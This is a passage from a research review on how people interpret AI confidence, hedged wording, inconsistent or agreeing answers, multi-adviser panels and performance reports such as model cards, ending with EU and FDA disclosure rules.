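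This pattern is suggestive at best. Suresh and colleagues divided participants into five groups by skill, and the difference in the animal task was significant in only one group (p = 0.043). With five tests, chance alone would produce at least one such result about 20% of the time. Participants also chose whether to watch the video on some questions, so those who watched may have differed from those who did not.

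### How well do language models know when they are right?

A language model can report its confidence as a number when asked. Researchers can also calculate confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, or from how much its answers differ when the question is repeated. These methods can give different results for the same answer.

Michael and colleagues asked eleven models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, to report how likely their answers were to be correct. The models reported 88% on average but were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and estimated the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years of the true age. On the hardest version, they reported 34% confidence on average,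 when the real chance was about 10%.

On the lifespan test, newer models trained to reason step by step had an average calibration error of 3.7 points, compared with 15 points for ordinary chat models. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) similarly found that OpenAI's GPT-5 was fairly well calibrated on clinical questions, while an open model from Mistral was close to 100% confident but right about half the time. But none of the models in that study became much less confident when the questions left out information or stressed uncertainty.

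*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that a model's reported confidence reflects how committed the model is to its answer more than whether the answer is correct. This can be true even if calibration has improved on average. Users who read reported confidence as the chance of being right may therefore be misled most by errors that the model would stick to.

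### Doubt in words

Most chatbot users see sentences, not confidence scores, so they have to infer the model's confidence from phrases such as "I'm fairly sure". People broadly agree on how to rank these phrases. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), 94 people gave percentages for fourteen expressions of uncertainty, and the average rose steadily with the confidence expressed.

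The phrases also affect what people do. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people would rely on answers to trivia questions when different phrases introduced them. Nobody relied on answers that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", while 52% relied on "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% on "I'm completely sure it's". All the shares are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. The participants had little besides the phrase to go on, which probably made its effect larger than it would be in a real conversation.

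Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used real answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Google's PaLM 2. Their 301 participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from its probabilities and did not show to participants.

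The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations did not do much better than guessing, with AUCs of only 0.59 to 0.60, so the explanations left out useful information that the internal probabilities contained. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy. The overestimate would probably be smaller in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only 55% and 50% of them right.

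In a second set of experiments, the researchers told the models to write explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure, and varied the length of the explanations. People's estimates followed the wording closely and also rose with length, even though longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Matching the wording to the models' internal confidence narrowed the gap between what the models could answer correctly and what people thought they could. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this matching by keeping only the responses whose wording happened to fit the model's confidence. The hedges participants saw during the experiment were unrelated to that confidence. In real use, people might learn that a hedge carries information and respond to it more strongly.

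Better estimates still did not lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, people gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. As in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, people could recognise a doubtful answer without knowing a better one. A hedge might be more useful if people could look the answer up, ask an expert or put off the decision, which they could not do here.

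Hedging can also make people reject right answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people judged whether an AI system had placed puzzle pieces correctly. Hedged messages made the system seem less confident (58.5 instead of 85.5 on a 100-point scale), and people accepted slightly fewer of its correct moves (74% instead of 79%). But they became better at telling correct moves from wrong ones. Another 42 people read messages that hedged whenever the system's measured uncertainty passed a threshold. They accepted only 60% of the correct moves and did not show a similar improvement, so the benefit of hedging seems to depend on which answers the system hedges.

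Turning a well-calibrated number into words adds another source of error. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how well language models explain predicted probabilities and their uncertainty in plain language. The models chose their words consistently, but the words did not match the probabilities well, particularly when describing uncertainty.

The way a model expresses uncertainty also affects how much people rely on it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites 2024 work by Kim and others in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal phrase about uncertainty. In the paper's own experiment, 192 people answered eight hard medical questions using prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step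 of the argument, or red shading on individual words, darker where the model was less certain.

Shading individual words made people agree with the model more often. Scores for whole answers and for steps did not, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw step scores also checked fewer outside sources, apparently because they relied on the scores instead. No display reliably improved people's accuracy.

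People may have agreed more because they treated unshaded words as confirmed. But the shading is a poor measure of whether a statement is true, because it was based on the probability of each word, which can be low just because several other words would have worked as well. The displays also used different methods to estimate uncertainty, so the experiment can't separate the effect of showing more detail from the effect of showing different information.

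## What do people do when a model gives different answers to the same question?

People think less of a language model when its answers to a question conflict, and they are less likely to replace their own answer with the model's. When the answers agree, people often take this as a sign that the model is right, although a model can repeat the same mistake. In most of the experiments, agreement changed how often people followed the model's advice but did little to help them tell right advice from wrong.

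### Why the answers vary

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next word, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. For example, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) report in *One vs. Many* that ChatGPT, when asked which country has the highest life expectancy, sometimes answered "Japan" and sometimes "Hong Kong", which was correct for 2023. They also found that responses usually start with the main answer and then support it. A different word near the start can therefore lead to a different and equally fluent argument.

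A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives "Japan" a probability of 60% and "Hong Kong" 40%. At a temperature of 1, those are the chances of getting each answer. At 0.5, the chance of "Japan" rises to 69%, and at 0.1 it rises to 98%. Someone who asked ten times at 0.1 would probably get ten identical answers, even though the model's original probabilities were 60% and 40%.

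Most chatbots hide this variation by showing a single answer. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) attributes this to designers imitating human conversation, in which people expect one reply. Google's Bard, which could show three responses at once, was an exception. Users who see one answer may then assume the model has one settled answer. If a model gets a question right 70% of the time, 30% of the people who ask it once will get a wrong answer, with no hint that asking again might have produced the right one.

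### Reading answers that conflict

Lee and colleagues tested how people respond when they can see a model's answers vary. They asked 252 people in the US and UK which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Each participant gave an answer, then read one, two or three passages the researchers had prepared from the output of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom, and others named Germany. Participants then answered three questions about the content and rated how capable the AI was.

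Conflict between passages slightly lowered people's ratings of the AI (by 0.16 standard deviations) and slightly raised their comprehension scores (by 0.13 standard deviations), after adjusting for factors such as the share of correct passages.

The effect on people's answers was larger. Among people whose first answer differed from the AI's, 54 of 57 (95%) switched to the AI's answer when they read one passage or several that agreed. When three passages conflicted, 38 of 54 (70%) switched to the majority's answer. Conflict made people more likely to keep their own answer, but no better at judging when to keep it. They switched to the majority's answer 71% of the time when it was right (27 of 38) and 69% of the time when it was wrong (11 of 16). Two conflicting passages have no majority answer, so there is no such figure for them.

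The comprehension result is harder to interpret because the analysis cannot fully separate the effect of conflict from the effect of seeing a right answer. Scores rose with the share of passages that were right, apparently because people got no credit for accurately reporting what a wrong passage claimed. Passages conflicted only when at least one was right, so everyone who read conflicting passages saw a right answer, while people who read only wrong passages did not. On the one question about a detail that all the passages shared, conflict made no detectable difference.

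Lee and colleagues analysed the groups separately and found that conflict raised comprehension scores for people who read two passages but not for those who read three. Two conflicting passages leave no majority, so people have to weigh them, and some participants said that the conflict made them stop and think. With three passages, many people went with the majority and ignored the right answer when it was outnumbered. One participant felt confident that the answer was Germany because two of the three passages named it.

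Counting votes can't be the whole explanation, because it should help when a model is usually right. If each passage independently has a 70% chance of being right, the majority of three is right 78% of the time. Lee and colleagues therefore suspect that three passages were also too much to read and that people skimmed them.

Lee and colleagues then resampled their data to imitate models that were right between 50% and 98% of the time. Reading two passages gave better comprehension scores than reading one at every level of accuracy, while reading three gave worse scores at nearly every level. But the advantage of two passages grew as accuracy rose, which is odd if conflict between the passages causes it, because only about 4% of pairs would conflict at 98% accuracy. The result at that level depends mainly on comparing 18 people who read two right passages with 18 who read one, so it may reflect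 chance or the benefit of reading the same thing twice. They recommend showing two answers when a model is less than about 90% accurate, but this evidence is too weak to settle the question.

### Is agreement a sign of accuracy?

Swoopes and colleagues showed 19 people, nearly all graduate students, GPT-4's answers to one of four questions. Each participant saw a single answer, ten answers, and ten answers with similar sentences highlighted in matching colours. Their questionnaire ratings of workload, trust and how human the system seemed did not differ significantly between the three displays, though a study this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

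In interviews, several participants took matching answers as evidence of accuracy. One said that if the main answer stayed the same, they wouldn't check it on Google. Another thought ten matching answers suggested a reliable source. Differing answers lowered some people's trust, but one participant thought they showed how much the model knew. People were more open to variety when the question asked for advice about work–life balance.

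Swoopes and colleagues ask what would happen if a model gave the wrong answer more often than the right one. One of their own questions is an example. Keira and Clarissa have brothers, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the eldest in her family, while Clarissa and Olive are the youngest in theirs. Which of them has an elder brother? The answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten GPT-4 answers reproduced in the paper begin by naming Keira, who can't have an elder brother because she is the eldest. Some of the eight later contradict themselves, but a reader who counted the opening statements would choose the wrong person.

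Agreement between a model's answers is good evidence only if its errors are fairly random. Suppose two models each get 70% of yes-or-no questions right. The first has a 70% chance of being right each time it answers a question. The second always gets the same 70% of questions right and the other 30% wrong.

| | Random errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that two answers agree | 58% | 100% |
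| Chance of being right when two answers agree | 84% | 70% |
| Chance of being right when ten answers agree | over 99.9% | 70% |

Asking the second model again doesn't reveal its errors. Real models fall between the two, and tests from 2026 suggest that they repeat errors often enough to matter, particularly on hard questions.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared four AI agents' behaviour across repeated attempts at the same tasks. On easy tasks, three of the four were right more often when they behaved consistently, by 7 to 17 percentage points. Consistency was a poor guide on hard tasks, where people would most need one, as 52 of the 61 consistent cases were scored as wrong. That is partly because "hard" meant that the models averaged less than 40% correct, and the paper treats only about 70% of those cases as true errors.

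Some errors also persist when the tester or the wording changes. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered difficult multiple-choice science questions several times, and the researchers used agreement among its answers as a measure of confidence. In 28% of the cases, the model was confidently wrong for every person who ran the test. Part of the agreement may have come from the order of the options, because the model tended to avoid option D whatever it contained. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) varied questions without changing their meaning, such as by paraphrasing them. Of 23,170 observations, 5% were highly consistent but wrong, and in 78% of those the model gave the same wrong answer to all three versions.

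A more consistent model is not always safer to believe. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) compared systems on legal documents. In one test, OpenAI's Astra gave the same label every time for 28 of 30 items, but six of those labels were wrong. Anthropic's Sonnet was consistent on only 25 items, but only one of those labels was wrong. Sonnet's consistent labels were therefore right 96% of the time, compared with 79% for Astra's, though thirty items are too few for a precise comparison.

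### Advice from several models

Asking a different model might expose errors that the first one repeats. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested this in *More Isn't Always Better* with 348 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether speed daters would want to meet again. In the main study, 260 of them gave a first answer on each of fifty cases, then saw advice from one, three or five AIs. Each AI was a decision tree, a simple model that sorts cases through a series of questions, and was right on exactly 70% of the cases. GPT-4o turned the main reasons for each prediction into a short explanation.

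People with three advisers were more accurate than people with one in the income task (73.7% and 70.6%) and the dating task (medians of 68% and 64%). Panel size made no significant difference in the reoffending task. People with five advisers were not significantly more accurate than people with one in any task. Tsuchiya and Baba take this as a sign that there is a best panel size. But each group had only about thirty people, and the dating result for five advisers came close to significance (p = 0.064), so the experiment doesn't establish that five advisers are worse than three.

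How the advisers voted had a much larger effect on behaviour. If advisers make independent errors and are each right 70% of the time, and the two answers are equally likely beforehand, then:

odds that the majority is right = (0.7 / 0.3)^(votes for − votes against)

The table shows the resulting probabilities beside the switch fractions, which here count switches to the majority's answer.

| Vote | Chance that the majority is right | Switched: income | Switched: reoffending | Switched: dating |
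|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 93% | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 2–1 | 70% | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 5–0 | 99% | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4–1 | 93% | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3–2 | 70% | 30% | 21% | 28% |

By this calculation, a 4–1 vote is as convincing as a 3–0 vote, yet people switched less often after a 4–1 vote. They also switched less often after a 3–2 vote than after a 2–1 vote. People may therefore respond to disagreement itself as well as to the margin. The comparison is rough, because separate groups of people saw the panels of three and the panels of five. The trees also learned from the same 500 cases, so they probably shared some errors, which would make unanimous advice less reliable than the calculation implies.

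Unanimity made people more likely to follow advice, whether it was right or wrong. In the income task with three advisers, people who disagreed with a unanimous panel switched to its answer about 90% of the time when it was right and 79% when it was wrong. After a split vote, they switched 46% and 40% of the time. Tsuchiya and Baba describe the response to unanimous panels as over-reliance, but they also found that these panels were more accurate than participants, so following them more often could still improve decisions.

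The evidence that people felt pressure to conform is weaker. Some participants wrote that they felt they had to go along with the majority, but others described counting votes as a sensible strategy. Average ratings of pressure were below 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6 and did not rise clearly with the number of advisers. Tsuchiya and Baba also tested whether people switched more often if they felt more pressure or thought the AI was more intelligent than themselves. Only three of the 18 correlations they tested were significant, and about one would be expected by chance. In a second study, giving the advisers faces, names and a conversational tone had no detectable effect on accuracy or reliance.

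Adding a second opinion can also make people reject good advice. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, had Mechanical Turk workers judge whether film reviews were positive or negative with help from an AI. Across two experiments with 944 people, always showing a second opinion made participants follow less wrong advice from the AI but reject more right advice. The results were similar whether participants were told the second opinion came from a person or from another AI. In a third experiment, with 336 people, some participants could choose whether to ask for a second opinion. Those who asked relied less on wrong advice without rejecting more right advice, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. Because they chose to ask, they may also have differed from other participants in ways the comparison could not account for.

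### When parts of one system disagree

A single model can give conflicting assessments of the same item when it is given different data about it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1. The researchers ran the model on the photographs, on the specifications and on both together. Everyone saw the advice based on both, and half the participants also saw the separate photograph and specification assessments. The researchers chose cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two separate assessments agreed, so agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right.

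| | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments agreed, hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Assessments agreed, shown | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Assessments disagreed, hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Assessments disagreed, shown | 69.4% | 46.7% |

When the assessments agreed, showing them made people follow the combined advice more, whether it was right or wrong. Because the advice was usually right, this raised the share of correct decisions by 3.8 percentage points, but people also caught fewer of its errors. When the assessments disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing.

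Agreement between two assessments is often informative outside the experiment, and participants got no feedback that could have taught them it was uninformative here. They may have mistakenly treated the two assessments as independent. Both came from the same model, which could apply the same wrong assumption about prices to the photographs and the specifications.

It is less clear why people ignored disagreement here but responded to it in the panel experiment. The combined advice may have seemed to settle the conflict already. The display also gave no indication that people should treat disagreement as a warning. Contradictions within a single explanation, which a later section covers, may be easier to recognise as a problem.

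### Variation that users can judge for themselves

An earlier medical study, *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021), found more promising results with a different kind of variation. It tested a display for a model that sorted heartbeats into four types, one normal and three abnormal. The display found the fifty past heartbeats that the model treated as most similar to the new one, and the most common type among them became the prediction. Users could overlay the traces of these heartbeats, which looked almost like a single line if they were similar and like a tangle if they varied.

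All 14 participants, 11 physicians and three medical students, said they gave the prediction less weight when the traces varied widely. They also agreed with fewer wrong predictions than with a standard display, which showed a confidence score and highlighted the parts of the trace that most influenced the model.

| | Agreed with right predictions | Agreed with wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard display | 64% | 73% |
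| Similar heartbeats | 70% | 48% |

In this study, participants became better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Their medical knowledge probably helped, because they could see how the traces differed and judge whether the difference mattered. One participant rejected a prediction of "normal" because the normal examples had a small wave that the patient's trace lacked. People who get several chatbot answers to an unfamiliar question often have no comparable way to choose between them.

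The evidence is limited, since each participant saw only four wrong predictions per display and the paper reports no significance test for the difference. Participants could also say that they wanted more information about the patient before accepting or rejecting a prediction, and they often did when the model was wrong. People in the Nobel laureate and used-car experiments did not have that option.

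## Does a performance report change what people do, and what do they go by without one?

Without a performance report, people tend to judge a model by how often it agrees with them on cases they feel sure about. This works only if they are usually right about those cases and don't make the same mistakes as the model. A report can correct a false impression, but a single accuracy figure leaves out much of what a user needs to know. In experiments, explaining the figure better has not improved people's decisions. There is little evidence on whether users read longer reports, or whether laws that require such reports change how people use models.

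### Judging a model by whether it agrees

Many users have no test results or feedback to go by. A college that rejects an applicant on a model's advice, for example, never learns how that applicant would have done. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) studies what people do in this position.

The three experiments used Mechanical Turk workers and the same speed-dating task as the earlier accuracy experiments. In a pilot study, 315 people predicted the outcomes of dates and rated their confidence. This showed which dates people tended to feel confident about and what most people would predict.

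In the first experiment, 301 people predicted the outcomes of twenty dates of the kind people feel sure about. They answered before and after seeing a model's prediction, but never learned whether they or the model were right. The researchers chose the model's predictions to match the most common human answer on 8, 14 or all 20 dates, depending on the group. In every group, the model was right on 14 dates.

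| Model matched most people on | Right where most people were right (14 dates) | Right where most people were wrong (6 dates) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 dates | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 14 dates | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| 20 dates | 14 | 0 | 14 |

Everyone then made predictions about ten more dates, of the kind people feel unsure about, with identical advice. People whose model had agreed with them most switched to its answer more often than people whose model had agreed with them least, by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49). This held whether the advice was right or wrong. People also thought the model was more accurate, competent and reliable when it had agreed with them more.

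They therefore relied most on the model that could help them least. Someone who gave the most common answer on each of the first twenty dates would have got 14 right without help, and the model with the highest agreement would have corrected none of their six mistakes. The model with the lowest agreement was right on all six, but wrong on six other dates that most people got right.

### When agreement is a good guide

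Suppose a person is right on a share p of the yes-or-no cases they feel sure about, a model is right on a share m of them, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p × m + (1 − p) × (1 − m)

| Person's accuracy when sure | Agreement with a 90% accurate model | Agreement with a 60% accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 60% |
| 90% | 82% | 58% |
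| 70% | 66% | 54% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

If someone is always right when they feel sure, the share of those cases in which the model agrees with them is the model's accuracy. But the most common answers in the first experiment were right only 70% of the time. Someone who was right that often would agree with the 90% accurate model in only about two more cases out of twenty than with the 60% accurate model, too few to tell the models apart. If they also believed they were always right, they would conclude that the 90% model was only 66% accurate, and would probably follow it too little.

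The formula doesn't apply if the person and the model tend to make the same mistakes, as they might if the model learned from past human decisions. Frequent agreement then makes the model look more accurate than it is. A model's performance on cases that feel easy may also be a poor guide to its performance on hard ones, where people most need help. Participants still carried their impression of the model over from dates they felt sure about to dates they were unsure about.

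### Adding a score, or taking away confidence

In their second experiment, Lu and Yin gave 466 new participants the simplest kind of performance report. After twenty dates, participants read that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of those dates. Those who read 80% followed the model more on later dates. The model had also matched most people's answers on either 50% or 80% of the dates, but this level of agreement no longer had a detectable overall effect on how much participants followed it.

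Among people who read that the model was 80% accurate, those whose model had agreed with them less often seemed to follow it slightly more, though the difference was not significant. Lu and Yin suggest that these people had started to doubt themselves, and they had good reason to. If a model is right on 16 of 20 yes-or-no questions and a person disagreed with it on 10, the person got between 6 and 14 right. If they disagreed on only 4, they got between 12 and 20 right. A model's score can therefore help people judge their own ability even if nobody marks their answers.

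The third experiment, with 402 people and no feedback, tested whether how sure people feel when they agree or disagree with a model affects how much they follow it later. The model matched the most common answer on eight of twelve dates in every group. Disagreeing with the model on dates they felt sure about made people follow it less later, but only if they had also felt sure on most of the dates where they agreed with it. Lu and Yin warn that people who feel they lack expertise may not be alarmed enough when a model contradicts something they are sure of.

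That result is less secure than the first two. The groups judged different dates, and the researchers excluded 94 people who had agreed with the model more than eight times, in order to make agreement equal across the groups. Excluding people because of how they answered can undo the balance that random assignment creates.

*Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) found much less evidence that people judge a model by how often it agrees with them. In the study, 493 Mechanical Turk workers predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Ten of the first fifteen cases were difficult, and the researchers switched between two equally accurate models so that the advice matched each person's own answer on one, five or nine of those ten.

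On fifteen later cases, people whose model had agreed with them more often did not clearly follow it more. Among people who got no feedback, those with five agreements switched to the model's answer about 9 percentage points more often than those with one, but this increase was significant only when the analysis was limited to difficult cases. Nine agreements had no clear effect.

The formula above may explain why the two studies differ. Fogliato and colleagues varied agreement on cases that people found difficult, and participants answered only 45% of those correctly, no better than guessing. A model's agreement with a guess is almost no evidence of its accuracy, so participants were right to ignore it. They had also read that the model was well calibrated and could see its probability for each defendant, so they needed a rule of thumb less.

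When people got no feedback, having the model agree with them made them more confident in their own predictions. This could be a problem in jobs where outcomes are slow to appear, because a model that often agrees with its users may make them more confident without making them more accurate.

### What a performance report contains

The shortest report is a single accuracy percentage, which gives every mistake the same weight. Longer reports break it down, usually with some of these measures:

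- Precision is the share of the cases the model flags that really have the condition it looks for.
- Recall, or sensitivity in medicine, is the share of cases with the condition that the model flags.
- Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that the model correctly leaves unflagged.
- Subgroup results give such figures separately for, say, women and men, or for different hospitals.

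Subgroup results matter because an average can hide poor performance. If 80% of patients belong to one group, a model that is right for 95% of that group and 70% of the other patients is 90% accurate overall.

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and others proposed the model card, a short document that gives such results along with a model's intended uses and limitations. Companies that develop language models also publish system cards, which can run to hundreds of pages and cover safety tests as well as performance. Someone deciding whether to believe a chatbot's answer would have to work out which of the many test results, if any, apply to their question.

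A short medical example shows how a single figure can mislead. Suppose a test for a disease has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 5% of the people who take it have the disease. These are the results for 1,000 people:

| | Have the disease | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Negative result | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The test is right for 900 of the 1,000 people, so its accuracy is 90%. But only 45 of its 140 positive results (32%) are right, compared with 99.4% of its negative results. Someone who reads "90% accurate" and treats every positive result as a diagnosis will misdiagnose about two-thirds of the people who test positive. Accuracy is also a poor way to compare tests here, because a test that was negative for everyone would be 95% accurate and find nobody who was ill.

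Precision depends on how common the disease is. In a specialist clinic where half the patients have it, 90% of the same test's positive results would be right. A report from that clinic could badly mislead a doctor who screens the general public, even if the test's sensitivity and specificity were the same in both places.

### Does explaining the figure help?

People might use an accuracy figure poorly because they don't understand what it means. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) tested this with 281 paid participants recruited through Prolific. Each participant decided whether to approve each of ten loan applications, once before seeing a system's advice and once after.

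One group saw only the advice, and another also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third group read the figure with an analogy comparing the system's reliability to the accuracy of a five-day weather forecast, the efficacy of the AstraZeneca covid vaccine or the punctuality of French trains.

Neither the figure nor the analogies had a detectable effect on how often people followed the system. The study was large enough to detect moderate differences but could have missed small ones, and it tested only one level of accuracy. Its result fits the speed-dating experiments, in which test figures of 60% and 70% had much the same effect as no figure.

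The analogies seem to have made decisions worse. People who read an analogy were right 48% of the time, compared with 55% for those who read only the figure and 54% for those who read neither. He et al. suggest that the analogies made people more aware that the system could fail. But people who read an analogy did not trust or follow the system detectably less than the others, so this explanation is speculative.

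The system got seven of the ten cases right, so participants would have been right 70% of the time if they had always followed it. The paper's error counts imply that their final answers matched the system's advice about 79% of the time when it was wrong but only 65% of the time when it was right. They needed to follow the system more often on the cases it got right, but an overall accuracy figure can't show which cases those are.

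He and colleagues think people relied too little on the system because they overestimated their own ability. That is plausible, since twenty people who tried the task without advice were right only 43% of the time. But the main experiment did not measure how good people thought they were at the task.

It is also unclear how much the analogies improved understanding, because people only rated their own. Those who knew the subject of their analogy well said they understood the system better and found the comparison more useful. Of the 102 people who saw an analogy, 32 commented on it favourably and 57 unfavourably. Some did not know how punctual French trains were, some distrusted weather forecasts, and others thought the percentage was already clear enough.

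The vaccine analogy was also misleading. A vaccine with 75% efficacy reduces the rate of illness by three-quarters compared with no vaccine, which is not the same as a model being right about three-quarters of loan applications.

In a follow-up study, 248 people each saw analogies from all three subjects, so that a dislike of one subject would matter less. The analogies again did not help people follow the system when it was right and override it when it was wrong.

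### Which mistakes will people accept?

A report with both precision and recall lets people weigh false alarms against missed cases. Kay, Patel and Kientz (2015) developed a survey in *How Good is 85%?* to find out how users make that trade-off for a particular application. They recruited 50 participants for their first study through mailing lists, Facebook and word of mouth.

Participants read descriptions of imaginary systems, such as a home alarm that recognises members of the household. They rated how acceptable each system's accuracy would be at up to sixteen combinations of precision and recall, ranging from 50% to 100%. Kay and colleagues presented these as counts instead of percentages because earlier research had found that people reason better with counts. For example, participants read that an electricity monitor had detected eight of the ten times someone used a clothes dryer.

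They then looked for a formula that predicted the ratings, and the best fit was a weighted average of this kind:

score = precision^α × recall^(1 − α)

The weight α runs from 0, if people care only about recall, to 1, if they care only about precision. One group rated two versions of the home alarm. The estimate of α was 0.42 for the version that texted the owner about a stranger and 0.53 for the version that called the police, so people put more weight on avoiding false alarms when a false alarm would bring the police.

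The table applies these weights to two alarms. Alarm A catches every intruder, but half its alerts are false. Alarm B never raises a false alert but misses half of all intruders. The F1 score, a common summary of precision and recall, weights them equally.

| | F1 score | Score if it sends a text | Score if it calls the police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm A | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Alarm B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

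A report that gave only the F1 score would make the alarms look equally good. By the survey's weights, people would prefer A if the alarm sent texts and slightly prefer B if it called the police. A developer could therefore make an imperfect model more acceptable without improving it, by changing what happens when it raises an alert.

These estimates are rough. Ratings of the same text-message alarm by another group of participants gave an α of 0.30, so the two groups' values for that alarm differed about as much as one group's values for the text-message alarm and the alarm that calls the police. It is also unclear from the data whether people value precision more than recall when an alarm calls the police.

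A second study suggests that people may respond less to accuracy when they use a system than when they answer a survey about one. Kay and colleagues asked 22 people to rate imaginary weather forecasts and forecasts they already used, whose real accuracy the researchers knew. Ratings of the real forecasts varied less with accuracy, and people found them more acceptable than equally accurate imaginary ones. Neither study measured whether people acted on a system's output.

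### Which details decide the choice of model?

In *Big Data and Trust in Public Policy Automation*, Waggoner, Kennedy and colleagues (2019) asked 661 Mechanical Turk workers to choose between imaginary algorithms that would advise judges on criminal sentences. The researchers varied the algorithms' features at random to measure how much each feature affected the choice, a method called a conjoint experiment.

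The descriptions covered six features: the amount of training data, the number of facts considered about each defendant, where the data came from, who designed the algorithm, whether its code was public, and what role humans had. The first two had the strongest effects. People preferred algorithms trained on 500,000 or a million records to those trained on a thousand, and algorithms that considered 137 facts to those that considered two.

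Neither number shows that an algorithm is accurate. Waggoner and colleagues took the number 137 from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, and they cite a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid in which a model with only two inputs did as well as COMPAS. But the descriptions in the experiment gave no accuracy figures, so participants had to guess which algorithm was better, and more data is a reasonable clue. The experiment can't show whether they would still have preferred the larger numbers if they had seen test results.

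Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward (2019), in *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms*, found in a conjoint experiment that several features that often concern scholars mattered little to the public. In their other experiments, people trusted algorithms more than other sources of advice, even when they knew very little about the algorithm or had read that humans were just as good at the task. So a missing performance report may not deter many people.

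In *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, a conjoint experiment with 1,213 US adults, people found it more acceptable for a government to use an algorithm if those affected would receive notices and explanations, could ask for a hearing and would have a human involved in the decision. These features protect the people affected, but they don't help an official decide whether a particular prediction is right.

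People's choices in surveys may also differ from what they do when given advice. *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) found that 1,019 people with experience in policing or law voiced doubts about algorithms but were still willing to use the algorithms' advice in realistic scenarios.

### Do people read the details?

Waggoner and colleagues also recorded which details people looked at. A separate website hid each feature of an algorithm behind a box, and people had fifteen seconds to open boxes before deciding whether they would support the algorithm's use in their state. Participants had ranked the amount of training data as the most important feature, but they opened the boxes more or less at random, or in the order shown, and kept the training data box open only slightly longer than the others.

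Only 231 of the 661 participants completed this part, which required them to follow a link and enter an ID. The inconvenience may explain this more than a lack of interest in the details, but a model card behind a link could have the same problem.

This experiment is still far from a test of whether people use model cards. Participants opened the boxes because a paid task asked them to, whereas a loan officer would have to find the card, make time to read it and remember it when a doubtful case came up. A direct test would give a randomly chosen half of a model's users access to its card, record who opened it, and compare how often each group followed the model's advice when it was right and when it was wrong. The same design would work for system cards.

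### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use that describe the system's purpose, its accuracy and how the developer measured it, circumstances that could affect its performance and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. The instructions go to the organisation that uses the system and may never reach the person who sees each prediction, though the organisation must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence and training.

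A 2026 amendment postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems with uses such as hiring and lending, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The Act largely lets the developer choose the accuracy measures. The developer of the disease test above could therefore report 90% sensitivity and specificity in the instructions and leave a hospital to work out that most positive results among its own patients would be wrong.

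The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires medical devices, including those that use AI, to carry adequate directions for use. In nonbinding draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that the labelling of AI devices also describe how well the model performs, and suggested a model card as one way to do this.

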